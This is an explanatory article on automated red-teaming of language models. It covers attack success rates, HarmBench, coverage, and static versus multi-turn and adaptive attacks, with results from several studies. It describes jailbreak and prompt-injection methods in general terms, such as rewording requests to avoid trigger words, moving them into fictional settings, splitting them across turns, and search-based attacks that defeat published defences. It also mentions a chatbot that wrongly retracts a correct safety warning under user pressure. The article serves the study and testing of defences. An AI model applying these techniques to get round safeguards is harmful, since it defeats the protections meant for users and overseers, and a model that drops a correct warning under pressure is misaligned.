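# Adding multi-turn attacks and adversarial mutation to automated red-teaming of language models

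## What is an automated red-teaming framework, and what does its coverage mean?

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its faults before somebody hostile does. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, the attack is usually text written to draw out something the developer has tried to prevent, such as weapon-making instructions or another customer's address. People can do this by hand, and OpenAI employed panels of them before it released GPT-4, as Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues note in *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025). But human testers are expensive, and crowds of them tend to reuse the same few templates. An automated red-teaming framework is software that sends the attacks, checks the replies and counts the failures.

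### Following one probe through the parts

Suppose a garden centre puts a chatbot on its website. The bot's hidden instructions contain a staff discount code, MARIGOLD, and an order never to give it to customers. The framework starts from a list of behaviours, which are the bad outcomes the test tries to produce. One is "reveals the staff discount code", and others might be "insults a customer" or "invents a refund policy".

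The framework also needs a source of probes, each of which is a single attack input. The source can be a file of hand-written messages or a second language model, called the attacker model, that writes them. Here the probe is a message from someone who claims to have started on the tills this morning and asks which code to type in. The framework sends it to the target, which is the whole system under test, including the model, its hidden instructions, and any filters and tools around it. The bot replies, a judge decides from the reply whether the attack succeeded, and a report adds up the verdicts.

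The simplest judge is a rule that searches the reply for the word MARIGOLD. If the bot declines to name the code but hints that it is an orange flower people plant next to tomatoes, the rule marks the reply as safe. A language model judge would probably catch the hint, but such judges also make mistakes. In *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, the security company NVISO ran a testing tool called promptfoo against a deliberately vulnerable chatbot, and the tool's judge passed 93.33% of the test cases. A manual check found one break that the judge had missed, which lowered the figure to 86.66%. Those percentages fit a run of about fifteen cases, so one misjudged reply changed the result by almost seven points.

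Promptfoo also splits the probe source into two parts. "Plugins" generate malicious requests that target a particular weakness, and "strategies" determine how to deliver them, for instance in disguised spelling or over several turns of conversation. The same request can therefore be sent in many forms.

The usual headline number is the attack success rate, or ASR, and it comes in two versions that are easy to mix up. Say the garden centre tests five behaviours with ten probes each, and the code leaks in reply to three probes while everything else holds. The ASR is 6% of attempts (3 of 50) but 20% of behaviours (1 of 5). Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it over attempts, for one behaviour $y$, one attack method $g$ and one target $f$:

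$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f_T(x_i),\,y)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_N$ are the probes that the method produced for the behaviour, $f_T(x_i)$ is the target's reply, cut off at $T$ tokens (word fragments), and the judge $c$ returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of conversational attacks, instead reports the share of behaviours for which the attack succeeded.

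Either version needs a detailed description of the test. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, asks that a safety test specify at least the list of behaviours, the attacker's access, the number of attempts and the stopping rule, the judge, the burden on harmless users, and the exact version and settings of the target. If one of these is missing, two success rates that look comparable may measure different things.

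### HarmBench and its 159 behaviours

Many early papers on automated attacks used their own tests. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine distinct set-ups in earlier work, and they showed that one neglected setting, the length of reply the target may generate, could change the ASR by up to 30%. They presented HarmBench at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning to address this problem. It fixes the behaviours, the reply length and the judge so that different attacks and models can be compared.

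HarmBench lists 510 behaviours in seven kinds of harm, including cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. The researchers wrote them using the usage policies of four AI companies as a guide. Two hundred are self-contained requests, called "standard" behaviours. Another 100 come with a passage of context, 100 ask for copyrighted text, and 110 come with an image. A fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2 model judges the responses for everything except copyright. It counts an attack as successful whenever the target model clearly tried to do the harmful thing, even if the result is poor, such as malware that does not run. A HarmBench score therefore measures whether a model attempts harmful requests more than how dangerous its output is.

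Later papers often use only 159 of HarmBench's 510 behaviours. HarmBench's official split assigns 41 of the standard requests to tuning and 159 to testing, as *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) sets out. Zhang and colleagues used the 159 test requests in May 2026. In October, *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same requests, which date from February 2024, against targets as new as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

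This subset leaves out the behaviours that come with a passage of context, which are some of the more interesting ones. In the original experiments, attacks succeeded considerably more often on these contextual behaviours. In a small test, Google searches turned up answers for none of 20 sampled contextual behaviours, but for half of a sample from AdvBench, an older list on which the researchers partly modelled the standard behaviours. The 159 behaviours in the subset are therefore the part of HarmBench closest to what already existed.

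Papers also use other selections of HarmBench behaviours. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) runs its static tests on all 400 text behaviours and its adaptive tests on a random 50, only 22 of which are standard requests. Two papers can therefore both report HarmBench scores but test few of the same behaviours.

### What coverage means

Coverage is how much of a stated space a test exercises, so a coverage figure is meaningless unless the reader knows what the space is. For a language model, that space has several dimensions, and a test can cover one thoroughly and the others very little.

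The most obvious axis is the kind of harm, since fifty probes for the discount code give no information about invented refund policies. The attack method is another, because a bot that refuses a request made with a plausible excuse may still comply when the same request arrives as a role-play or in a cipher. The number of turns (each turn is one message to the target and its reply) matters if the bot remembers the conversation. Language and medium form another axis. Purpura and colleagues cite GPT-4, which was vulnerable to attacks in languages with little training data because its safety training had not included them. Finally, some failures are possible only because of the system around the model. NVISO's test chatbot could fetch company documents and send email, and only the model's compliance with its instructions kept ordinary users away from those tools.

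Two papers by one researcher show that more probes do not help with that last axis. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) tested small simulated applications against a list of ten risks for applications built on language models, maintained by the security community OWASP. The fixed set of 17 probes covered five of the ten risks. The other five, which include tampered training data and unsafe handling of the model's output, each needed a different target. On an application with no defences, the 17 probes produced 40 "findings" because the software sent the same probe to several addresses and counted each piece of evidence separately. Of these figures, only five out of ten is a measure of coverage.

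The follow-up, *Isolating LLM Alignment from Regex* (Maiorano, 2026), started from 45 probes, used a language model to produce variants, and ran the results repeatedly. This gave about 1,555 pairs of probe and run, which still covered only the same five kinds of risk. Repeated runs are useful because a model may refuse a request four times and comply the fifth, but they improve the estimates only for cases the suite already covers. *RACC* (2026) computes coverage from the model's internal representations and finds the same pattern. Adding redundant prompts to a test suite barely raises its score, and replacing good prompts with redundant ones lowers it markedly.

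The broadest audit so far is *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), which sorts attacks from 932 papers into a grid. Its four rows are the attacker's goals (harmful output, control of tools, private information, disruption of the service), and its six columns are techniques. HarmBench and two benchmarks for AI agents, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, together cover at most 6 of the 24 cells. All 18 of HarmBench's attack methods fall in the harmful-output row. The coverage figure depends heavily on how the cells are weighted. If each cell counts in proportion to the number of attack types known in it, coverage rises to about 80%, because the benchmarks cover the cells where most of the research is. Iyer and colleagues prefer the unweighted count because research attention is a poor guide to how much a threat matters. That seems right for finding blind spots, though treating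 all 24 cells as equally important is also a judgement.

The grid also has no axis for the number of turns. An attack that gradually persuades a model to produce harmful output over a conversation would probably go in the persuasion column, in a cell that HarmBench already fills.

Some researchers use "coverage" in another sense. *AutoPI* (2026), on attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads, defines it as the share of known techniques that succeeded at least once. By this definition, an attacker who breaks every scenario with one technique has a high ASR and low coverage. This is a useful measure of an attacker's range, but a target that resists every attack would give a coverage of zero, however thorough the test. From here on, coverage means what a test has tried, whether or not it worked. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a framework with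 over 45 attack strategies but acknowledges that no fixed catalogue can be complete.

### Many queries are not many turns

An automated attack can send a target model many prompts without holding a multi-turn conversation with it. The standard example is PAIR, introduced by Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers, a judge scores the answer, and the attacker model uses the result to write a better prompt. By default, PAIR runs 30 such chains of up to three rounds each, for up to 90 prompts in total. The attacker model keeps the history of its chain, but the target receives each prompt as the start of a new conversation. TAP, the tree-search successor to PAIR introduced by Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) in *Tree of Attacks*, also gives the attacker model its past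 attempts while sending the target one prompt at a time, without the history.

In a multi-turn attack, the target sees the earlier turns of the conversation. Zhang and colleagues write its reply at turn $t$ as $r_t = \mathcal{M}(q_t \mid H_{t-1})$, where $\mathcal{M}$ is the target, $q_t$ is the new message and $H_{t-1}$ is everything both sides wrote before it. PAIR has no history term. At the garden centre, PAIR would be like ninety strangers who each try a different excuse on the bot, with a coach who hears how every attempt went. A multi-turn attack would be like one customer who chats about tomatoes, then about working in a shop, then about how staff discounts usually work. The two attacks may well exploit different weaknesses, since only the multi-turn attack can use what the bot said earlier in the conversation.

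Purpura and colleagues classify PAIR and TAP as "iterative" multi-turn attacks, although they add that these methods only track earlier versions of the same prompt. A tool that lists "multi-turn" as a feature may therefore either hold a conversation with the target model or only revise a single prompt over several attempts.

The number of turns in an attack is separate from whether the attack is adaptive. A static test fixes its inputs before the target runs, while an adaptive attack chooses its next input based on the target's responses so far. Feng and colleagues make the same distinction, and in their notation a single-turn attack is a plan of length one.

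| | Single-turn: the target receives each message afresh | Multi-turn: the target also receives the earlier turns |
|---|---|---|
| **Static** | A list of hand-written prompts; paraphrases saved before the run | A conversation scripted in advance (open-loop), as in SEMA |
| **Adaptive** | PAIR, TAP | A conversation written turn by turn from the replies (closed-loop), as in Crescendo, X-Teaming and SEMA-Auto |

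SEMA, the predecessor of SEMA-Auto, writes all the attacker's turns in a single pass. Crescendo starts with innocent questions and escalates, and X-Teaming has several models plan and revise the conversation together.

Some attacks don't fit neatly into the table. Zhang and colleagues describe three attacks (Chain of Attack, Foot-In-The-Door and ActorBreaker) that plan all their messages in advance but rewrite any that fail. These fall between the static and adaptive rows. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn attacks, includes a type that splits a harmful task across separate sessions and combines the answers afterwards. The attacker takes many steps, but no session contains the whole task, so the target receives what look like unrelated requests.

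Mutation, which means making new probes by altering existing ones, has no cell of its own because it can be static or adaptive. Paraphrases that a program writes and saves before the run are static, while PAIR's rewriting is adaptive. Maiorano's second study ran PAIR against a dummy application with no defences, saved the resulting prompts, and then sent them to the real target. That test was static, although an adaptive process had produced its prompts.

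### The claim under examination

Many frameworks still rely on the top-left cell, a fixed list of handwritten single prompts. These lists lack both multi-turn attacks and adversarial mutation, which are often described as the main things missing from such frameworks. *FERRET* (2026) makes part of this diagnosis, observing that most automated red teaming is single-turn and text-only. However, its criticism about turns concerns methods that already learn their own prompts, so mutation is hardly missing from research systems.

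For the claim to hold, conversations and mutated probes would have to expose failures that a longer list of ordinary prompts would not. Those failures would also have to matter more than the gaps on the other axes, and other work points to several such gaps. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes attacks that are strong but narrow, and evaluations that put too little emphasis on novelty, reproducibility and the range of harms. Iyer and colleagues found that none of the six public benchmarks they checked tests service disruption, which is an entire row of their grid. A framework could add both conversations and mutation and still not test for service disruption.

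## What does a fixed list of single prompts measure well, and what does it miss?

A fixed list of prompts takes little compute to run, needs no attacker model, and gives the same test every time. If the garden centre saves fifty messages in a file and sends them to its chatbot every Monday, a new failure this Monday points to a change in the bot (or to chance, since models do not always answer the same way). Programmers call this a regression test, which checks that whatever worked last week still works. Anyone who doubts a failure can resend the message that caused it.

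Fixed prompts also make it easier to measure what an attack contributed. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, both as written and rewritten with known jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's refusals). The models gave unsafe replies to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the jailbroken ones. Because the underlying requests, the models and the judge were the same in both conditions, the difference of 7.57 percentage points should mostly reflect the jailbreaks. Without the results for the plain requests, a reader might attribute the whole 18.65% to the jailbreaks.

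Oddly, three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies to the jailbroken requests than to the plain ones. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may be robust, that they may have failed to understand the disguised requests, that the judge may have erred, or that the models may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. A model of that last kind would do well on any list of known jailbreaks, but we could infer little from its score about how it handles an unfamiliar one.

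### Seventeen probes and four dummy applications

Maiorano's 17-probe study shows both how exact a static test can be and how it can still mislead. The aim was attribution, meaning to find out which defence stops which kind of attack. Maiorano built four small dummy applications:

- One had no defences.
- One had only a phrase filter, which returned a canned refusal when a message matched one of eight patterns typical of known jailbreaks.
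- One had only budget controls: a cap on the length of replies, a single permitted model, and a limit of five requests per second.
- One had the filter and the budget controls, plus a login for the list of tools and a scrubber that removed passwords and personal data.

Maiorano fixed the probes and their expected results before the first run, then ran the suite ten times against each application. Each run took about ninety seconds. The table counts findings, and one probe can produce several.

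| Kind of attack (probes) | No defences | Phrase filter | Budget controls | Full stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak (6) | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information (3) | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Open access to tools (3) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leak of hidden instructions (2) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlimited use of resources (3) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **40** | **25** | **6** | **0** |

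Every count was identical in all ten runs. The phrase filter column is an example of good attribution, since 15 findings about jailbreaks and leaked instructions disappear and the other 25 remain.

The application in the budget column had no means of recognizing a jailbreak, yet the column shows no jailbreak findings. Maiorano traced this to the rate limit. The suite sends all its probes from one address, and some arrive in bursts that exceed the limit, so the application rejects the probes that follow, including jailbreaks. An attacker who sent prompts slowly enough to stay under the limit would have got through.

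In predictions fixed in advance, Maiorano expected the jailbreak, disclosure and leak probes all to succeed against budget controls. If they had produced as many findings there as on the undefended application, the total would have been 30 instead of 6. That is more than the filter's 25, so the steady fall from 40 to 25 to 6 to 0 depends partly on how fast the suite sent its messages. Repeating the run ten times could not reveal the problem, because the same thing happened each time.

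### Rewording the probes

In a second experiment, Maiorano used a separate list of 60 messages modelled on public benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each message five times, with instructions to keep the aim of the attack but avoid its trigger words. Maiorano sent the resulting 300 rewrites slowly enough to stay under the rate limit.

The phrase filter blocked 4 of the 20 original jailbreaks (20%) but 5 of their 100 rewrites (5%). For attempts to extract the hidden instructions, it blocked 2 of 8 originals (25%) and none of their 40 rewrites.

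The filter eliminated every jailbreak finding on the 17-probe list, but on the wider list it missed 16 of 20 jailbreaks before anybody had reworded them. This is probably because the short list closely matches the filter. The listed jailbreaks include a fake developer mode and an emotional appeal involving a grandmother, and the filter has a pattern for each. The two experiments score results differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, using a longer list of ordinary prompts seems to have exposed more of the filter's weakness than rewording did, which counts against the view that mutation is the main thing such lists lack.

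Maiorano also concludes that budget controls resist rewording. In the slowed-down test, they blocked 0% of both the originals and the rewrites. Rewording could not have lowered that rate, so the experiment provides no evidence for the conclusion. The conclusion is still plausible, because a cap on reply length works the same way however the attacker phrases the request.

The study's samples are also tiny, and five rewrites of one message are not five independent tests, so the reported p-values of 0.04 and 0.02 make the drops look more certain than they are. Maiorano checked only 15 of the 300 rewrites by hand to see whether they kept the original aim. More importantly, the four main targets are stubs, short programs that return set responses, with no language model that could refuse a request because of what it means.

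A fifth target did put Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the phrase filter, and its block rates were identical to the filter's own. The scoring counted only an error code or one fixed phrase as a block, so a refusal in Gemini's own words would have counted as a successful attack. The identical rates therefore don't show that Gemini's safety training added nothing. In the follow-up study, Maiorano found that, on mutated probes, a judge model detected many refusals that a phrase check would miss.

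Maiorano also has a commercial interest through an affiliation with Lumytics, the company that operates the proprietary engine used for the 17-probe tests. The follow-up discloses this affiliation, but the original paper declares no competing interests. The dummy applications, probes and raw results are public, so outsiders can check the numbers.

### Rewording on real models

Real models show the same weakness on a much larger scale. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) tested ten models on AdvBench and on HarmBench's 200 standard requests. They had noticed that these lists are full of blunt phrases a real attacker would be unlikely to use, such as an explicit request for help committing identity theft. They had GPT-5.1 replace the loaded words with neutral ones and move each request into an invented setting, such as a game world, while keeping the practical details.

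The original AdvBench prompts had an attack success rate (ASR), averaged over attempts, of 3.86%. Rewriting each prompt once, without feedback from the target model, raised that to 87.54%. For the HarmBench requests, the rate was 10.55% before the rewrite and 79.10% after it. OpenAI's older GPT-4o refused every original AdvBench prompt, but 81% of the rewrites succeeded against it. On StrongREJECT, which was not used to design the method, the average rose from 3.54% to 88.06%.

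Golchin and Wetter conclude that trigger words cause most of the refusals. This slightly overstates the result, because moving a request into a fictional setting is itself a well-known jailbreak, and the experiment does not separate its effect from that of the change in vocabulary. GPT-5.1 also judged the attacks it had written, but the scoring was stricter for the rewrites, which had to produce an answer that was practical as well as unsafe. The effect is so large that these problems probably change its size more than its direction.

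The lists also contain fewer distinct tests than their length suggests. Golchin and Wetter found that more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts are nearly identical to others on the list, by their similarity measure. After removing duplicates, they had 207 left. A model that has learned to refuse one heavily repeated request therefore gets credit for it many times.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

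In the tests described so far, nobody adjusted an attack after seeing the target's reply. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, let attackers do this as they tried to break 12 published defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, but most are meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read while working for somebody else.

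The 12 defences use four approaches. Three defences change the prompt. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. Another three, including Circuit Breakers and MetaSecAlign, train the model on examples of attacks. Four are filters, separate classifiers that screen for malicious text. The remaining two, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

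All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidates, scores them against the defended system, keeps the promising ones and uses them to propose more. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

- **Gradients.** The attacker uses the model's internal calculations to work out which changes to the text would help.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacker model makes five attempts per session, and training then adjusts it towards whatever scored well.
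- **Search.** A language model repeatedly mutates a pool of earlier attempts, guided by the target's output and a score from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries per scenario.
- **People.** More than 500 contestants competed for $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work against each defence, so the results can't be used to rank the defences. The attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 90% for most of them, although most of the original papers had reported figures near zero. Reinforcement learning reached 100% against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench. Search reached 96% against MetaSecAlign, whose developers had reported 2% on a static test. The PIGuard filter did better than most but still let through 71%. Search reached 76% against MELON when the attacker did not know about its hidden check, and 95% when the attacker knew how the check worked.

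The most quoted contrast concerns Prompt Sandwiching and Spotlighting, a defence that marks which text the model should trust. Nasr and colleagues report static success rates as low as 1% for this pair and rates above 95% under search. The detailed results vary a lot with the model behind the defence:

| Defence | Model | Static ASR | ASR under search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
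| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Spotlighting | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| Spotlighting | MetaSecAlign 70B | 1% | 99% | 37 |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 71% | 110 |

The 1% comes from Spotlighting combined with MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely changed even the static result. With GPT-5 Mini, it may have helped somewhat, since search succeeded in 47% of scenarios instead of 75%, but Nasr and colleagues warn that individual search runs vary a lot.

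The row for GPT-5 Mini without any defence is probably the most important. The static attack never worked on the undefended model, while search succeeded three times out of four. A team that added a useless defence to GPT-5 Mini and ran only the static attack would have measured a 0% attack success rate and could easily have credited the defence.

However, these figures do not isolate the effect of adaptation, because the search attacker could both learn from replies and try many more prompts. It had up to 800 attempts, while the static column comes from a single attack template in the AgentDojo benchmark. Against the undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search needed 13 queries. The search generated eight candidates per round, so about half of the successes probably came in the first two rounds, before the attacker could have learned much. A varied list of a hundred fresh prompts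 might have narrowed the gap considerably, but Nasr and colleagues do not report that comparison.

Even the search missed attacks that human contestants found. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one contestant succeeded in every scenario. The best individual contestant had a success rate of 75%.

### Why static scores come out too low

One cause is that developers fit defences to attacks they already know. Maiorano's filter is the crudest example, but training can have the same effect less visibly. Circuit Breakers, MetaSecAlign and a similar defence, StruQ, were all trained on attacks that their developers had collected or generated, and all failed against new ones. Nasr and colleagues point out that image recognition researchers had the same problem years earlier, when training on a fixed set of manipulated images gave little protection. Generating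 new attacks against the model throughout training worked better, but it protected only against the kinds of attack used.

Public prompts, such as those in AdvBench and HarmBench, can also end up in a model's training data, deliberately or not. Training on them raises the model's score without necessarily making it safer. Maple and colleagues withhold their attack prompts for this reason and to avoid helping attackers, so only reviewers they authorize can check the details.

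The evidence that this has inflated scores is fairly indirect. Golchin and Wetter think that companies' safety training and internal tests "likely" depend too much on the trigger words found in public lists, since removing those words worked on every model they tried. But a model might refuse blunt language because it is a good sign of harmful intent, whether or not the model has seen the lists. A better test would compare scores on public prompts with scores on unpublished prompts of the same kind. AILuminate, the safety benchmark that Maple and colleagues build on, should allow this comparison because it divides its prompts into a public practice set and a private official set.

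The third cause is statistical, and it would remain even if nobody had trained on anything. An ASR over attempts is an average, but an attacker needs only one prompt that works. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that prompt $x$ succeeds, let $x_1,\dots,x_N$ be the prompts on the list, and let $X$ be everything an attacker could send. Then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p(x_i)\;\le\;\max_{i}\,p(x_i)\;\le\;\sup_{x\in X}\,p(x)$$

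The left-hand side is the expected ASR, the middle is the success rate of the best prompt on the list, and the right-hand side is the highest success rate an attacker could achieve with any prompt. Suppose the garden centre tests 200 messages, and one of them gets the discount code every time and the others never do. The ASR is 0.5%, but a customer who knows that message succeeds 100% of the time. The garden centre can find this gap by reading its results message by message, but it would have to try new messages to find any gap between the middle and the right-hand side.

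In the contest, for example, only 0.2% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching at the medium reasoning setting. Despite this low average, contestants did beat the challenge, and other people can copy the text of a successful injection.

Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, found a similar spread when they attacked models that grade other models' answers. For each combination of model, task and prompt layout, they ran 18 separate searches for a text that would earn a good grade without a good answer. When GPT-5.4 graded maths problems with the simplest layout, the attacks from these searches succeeded 28% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points, because some searches found a very effective attack and others found almost nothing. Gros and Gleave also argue against reusing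 old attacks to compare defences, because an old attack may test one defence much harder than another, and the comparison then partly reflects which attacks the tester happened to have.

### When a static test is enough

Most systems will probably never face an attacker like this. Nasr and colleagues assume plenty of computing power because they want to know whether anyone can break a defence at all, however much effort it takes. For the garden centre, a leak of MARIGOLD would mean that some people get cheap tomato plants, and the most likely attacker is a customer who has copied a trick from a forum. A list of known tricks is close to the right test for that threat. Nasr and colleagues say that filters have practical value against unsophisticated attackers, even though none of the filters they tried stopped a determined one.

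This reply is reasonable up to a point. In the search experiments, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence. A patient hobbyist with a script could easily send that many, although they would not see the filter's confidence scores, which the search attack had access to. Also, once a skilled attacker posts a message that works, anyone can paste it in. A static list therefore protects against casual attackers only if somebody keeps adding new tricks to it.

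A defense with a low ASR can also make a model much less useful, which a list of attacks does not measure. PIGuard resisted the search better than the other filters, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it. A chatbot that refuses every message would pass any list of attacks, so a static suite should also include harmless requests.

A clean result on a static test shows only that this version of the target, with these settings, did not fail on these inputs during these runs, as far as the judge could tell. The test is still worth running before a launch or after a model update, because it takes little effort and will usually catch a published jailbreak that still works, which would be an embarrassing fault. A failure is more informative than a pass, since one confirmed successful attack proves that the weakness exists. If two defences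 both have a 0% attack success rate, the test does not show which is better, or even whether either did anything. To find out, the tester needs to run the same attacks with the defences switched off, and to use attacks strong enough to succeed there.

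## Do conversations find failures that repeated single prompts do not?

Some failures can only happen in a conversation. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied one where a model gives a correct answer, the user objects, and the model agrees that it made a mistake. The garden centre's chatbot might rightly warn a customer that foxgloves are poisonous, then take it back when the customer insists they are edible. A single prompt can't test this properly, because the bot has no earlier answer to take back. In the paper's experiments, attackers that learned from the target's replies triggered this failure 45% of the time on average, after a few thousand queries. Fixed conversations from existing benchmarks produced few failures or none.

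For behaviours like those in HarmBench, it is less clear whether conversations find additional failures. Instructions for making a weapon are as harmful in a first reply as in a sixth, so adding conversations is only worthwhile if they elicit instructions that the same number of separate prompts would not.

### Why earlier turns might matter

An attacker can spread a request over several messages so that no single message looks bad. A customer might ask the garden centre's bot whether staff get a discount, then whether the code is a word or a number, then whether it is the name of a flower. A filter that reads one message at a time would find little wrong with any of them. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) argues that jailbreak detectors must therefore take the conversation history into account.

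An attacker can also use the target's own answers as premises. If the bot has answered that new staff receive the code on their first morning, the attacker can treat that as settled and ask exactly what they receive. The target may be more likely to give an answer that is consistent with its earlier ones.

Safety training may also concentrate on explicit requests. Golchin and Wetter's experiments are consistent with this, since models that refused blunt requests answered most of them when they were reworded neutrally. A model trained mainly on blunt opening messages might not recognize the same request when it is worded neutrally and follows several minutes of harmless conversation. However, Golchin and Wetter needed only one message per request, so their result supports using rewording at least as much as using conversations.

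### The reported gains

The best-known early evidence comes from *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), in which professional human red-teamers held conversations with defended models. According to *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the red-teamers succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench behaviours, while automated single-turn attacks on strong defences had single-digit success rates. Li, Han and colleagues also published a set of 537 successful conversations, which later researchers have reused heavily.

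In that comparison, skilled people produced the conversations and programs produced the single prompts, so the number of turns was not the only difference. People also beat the automated search in Nasr and colleagues' contest, so some of the gap is probably due to the people.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, used language models instead of people to write the conversations. They collected about 3,000 harmful requests and trained the models to turn each one into a script of two to six messages. They tried the scripts on several target models, kept those that worked, rewrote some borderline ones, and trained the generators again on the successes. This produced 10,389 conversations covering 2,665 distinct requests.

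To measure what the extra turns add, Song and colleagues had ADV-LLM, a model trained to write single-turn attacks, produce one prompt for each request behind their conversations. The conversations had a higher ASR over attempts than the single prompts, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the five categories of harm where single prompts did worst, six-turn conversations raised the ASR by up to 44.8%, apparently in percentage points.

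Both conditions use the same requests but different attackers, and ADV-LLM may be a weaker attacker than the *MultiBreak* generators. The conversations had also been selected for success, while Song and colleagues describe no such selection for the single prompts. In addition, the 44.8% comes from categories picked for their low single-turn scores, some of which were probably low by chance and would have risen in any second test.

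Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, used a different design. They wrote 989 prompts about financial misconduct, such as insider trading and insurance fraud, and sent each one once to nine models. When a prompt failed, an attacker model took over. It read the target's reply and feedback from three judge models, wrote a new message, and continued until it succeeded or reached the fifth round. The table gives the cumulative ASR for three of the nine targets:

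| Target | Single prompt | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 53.3% | 76.3% | 89.0% | 93.8% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 59.4% | 65.0% | 72.2% | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Olmo-3-32B | 91.7% | 95.5% | 97.1% | 98.0% | 98.6% |

These figures cannot fall from one round to the next, because a prompt that has succeeded stays in the count. Round 2 also introduces an attacker model that rewrites the request, so it adds mutation and a second try as well as a second turn. It is unclear whether the target saw the earlier turns. Dimino and colleagues describe the attack as a dialogue, but in their notation, $a_t = m(q_t)$, each reply depends only on the newest message.

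They also conclude that longer attacks produce more severe disclosures, but they base this on a score that combines severity with how often the attack succeeds. Lower scores are worse, and the score falls whenever more prompts succeed, so it would have fallen even if average severity had not changed.

*AutoAdv* (Reddy, Saban and Zagula, 2025) reported gains of up to 24% over single-turn attacks. It used Grok 3 Mini to disguise 50 prompts each from AdvBench and HarmBench. After each refusal, Grok wrote a follow-up that addressed what might have caused it, for up to six turns. The attack success rate (ASR) reached 95% on Llama-3.1-8B, 86% on GPT-4o-mini and 99% on Qwen3-235B. An earlier paper with the same title, *AutoAdv* (2025), reported a much larger gap, with an ASR of 86% for five turns and 35% for one. The gap may be smaller in the later paper because its system's opening message is designed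 to succeed on its own, which leaves less for follow-ups to add.

The scoring in the later paper is lenient. The judge rates each reply from 1 to 5 for how convincing it is and again for how specific it is, then adds 5 points if the reply is not a refusal. A reply succeeds if it scores more than 7.5 out of 15, so one that doesn't refuse needs a combined rating of only 3, one point above the minimum. Replies that are useless to a criminal can therefore count as successes, and a long chat gives the target many opportunities to produce one.

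### More turns are also more tries

*AutoAdv* gives the six-turn attacker up to six chances to succeed and the single-turn attacker one, so the six-turn attacker should do better even if the target processes each message without access to the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues raise a similar concern that when conversational attacks are compared, a higher ASR may just reflect a larger search budget.

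The size of this effect is easy to work out when the tries are independent. If one try succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. All $k$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the probability of at least one success is

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If an attack has a $p = 5\%$ chance of eliciting a behaviour on each independent try, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. This increase comes from repetition alone, because the tries don't use earlier responses or any conversational context.

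However, the average success rate per try is not enough to predict the result. Suppose that half the behaviours succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 5%, but ten tries now break $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%, of the vulnerable half and none of the rest, which is 33% overall. With a hundred tries, the uniform case reaches 99% while the divided case cannot exceed 50%. The correct baseline applies the formula to each behaviour separately and then averages over all $B$ of them:

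$$\overline{P}_k = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left[1-(1-p_b)^k\right]$$

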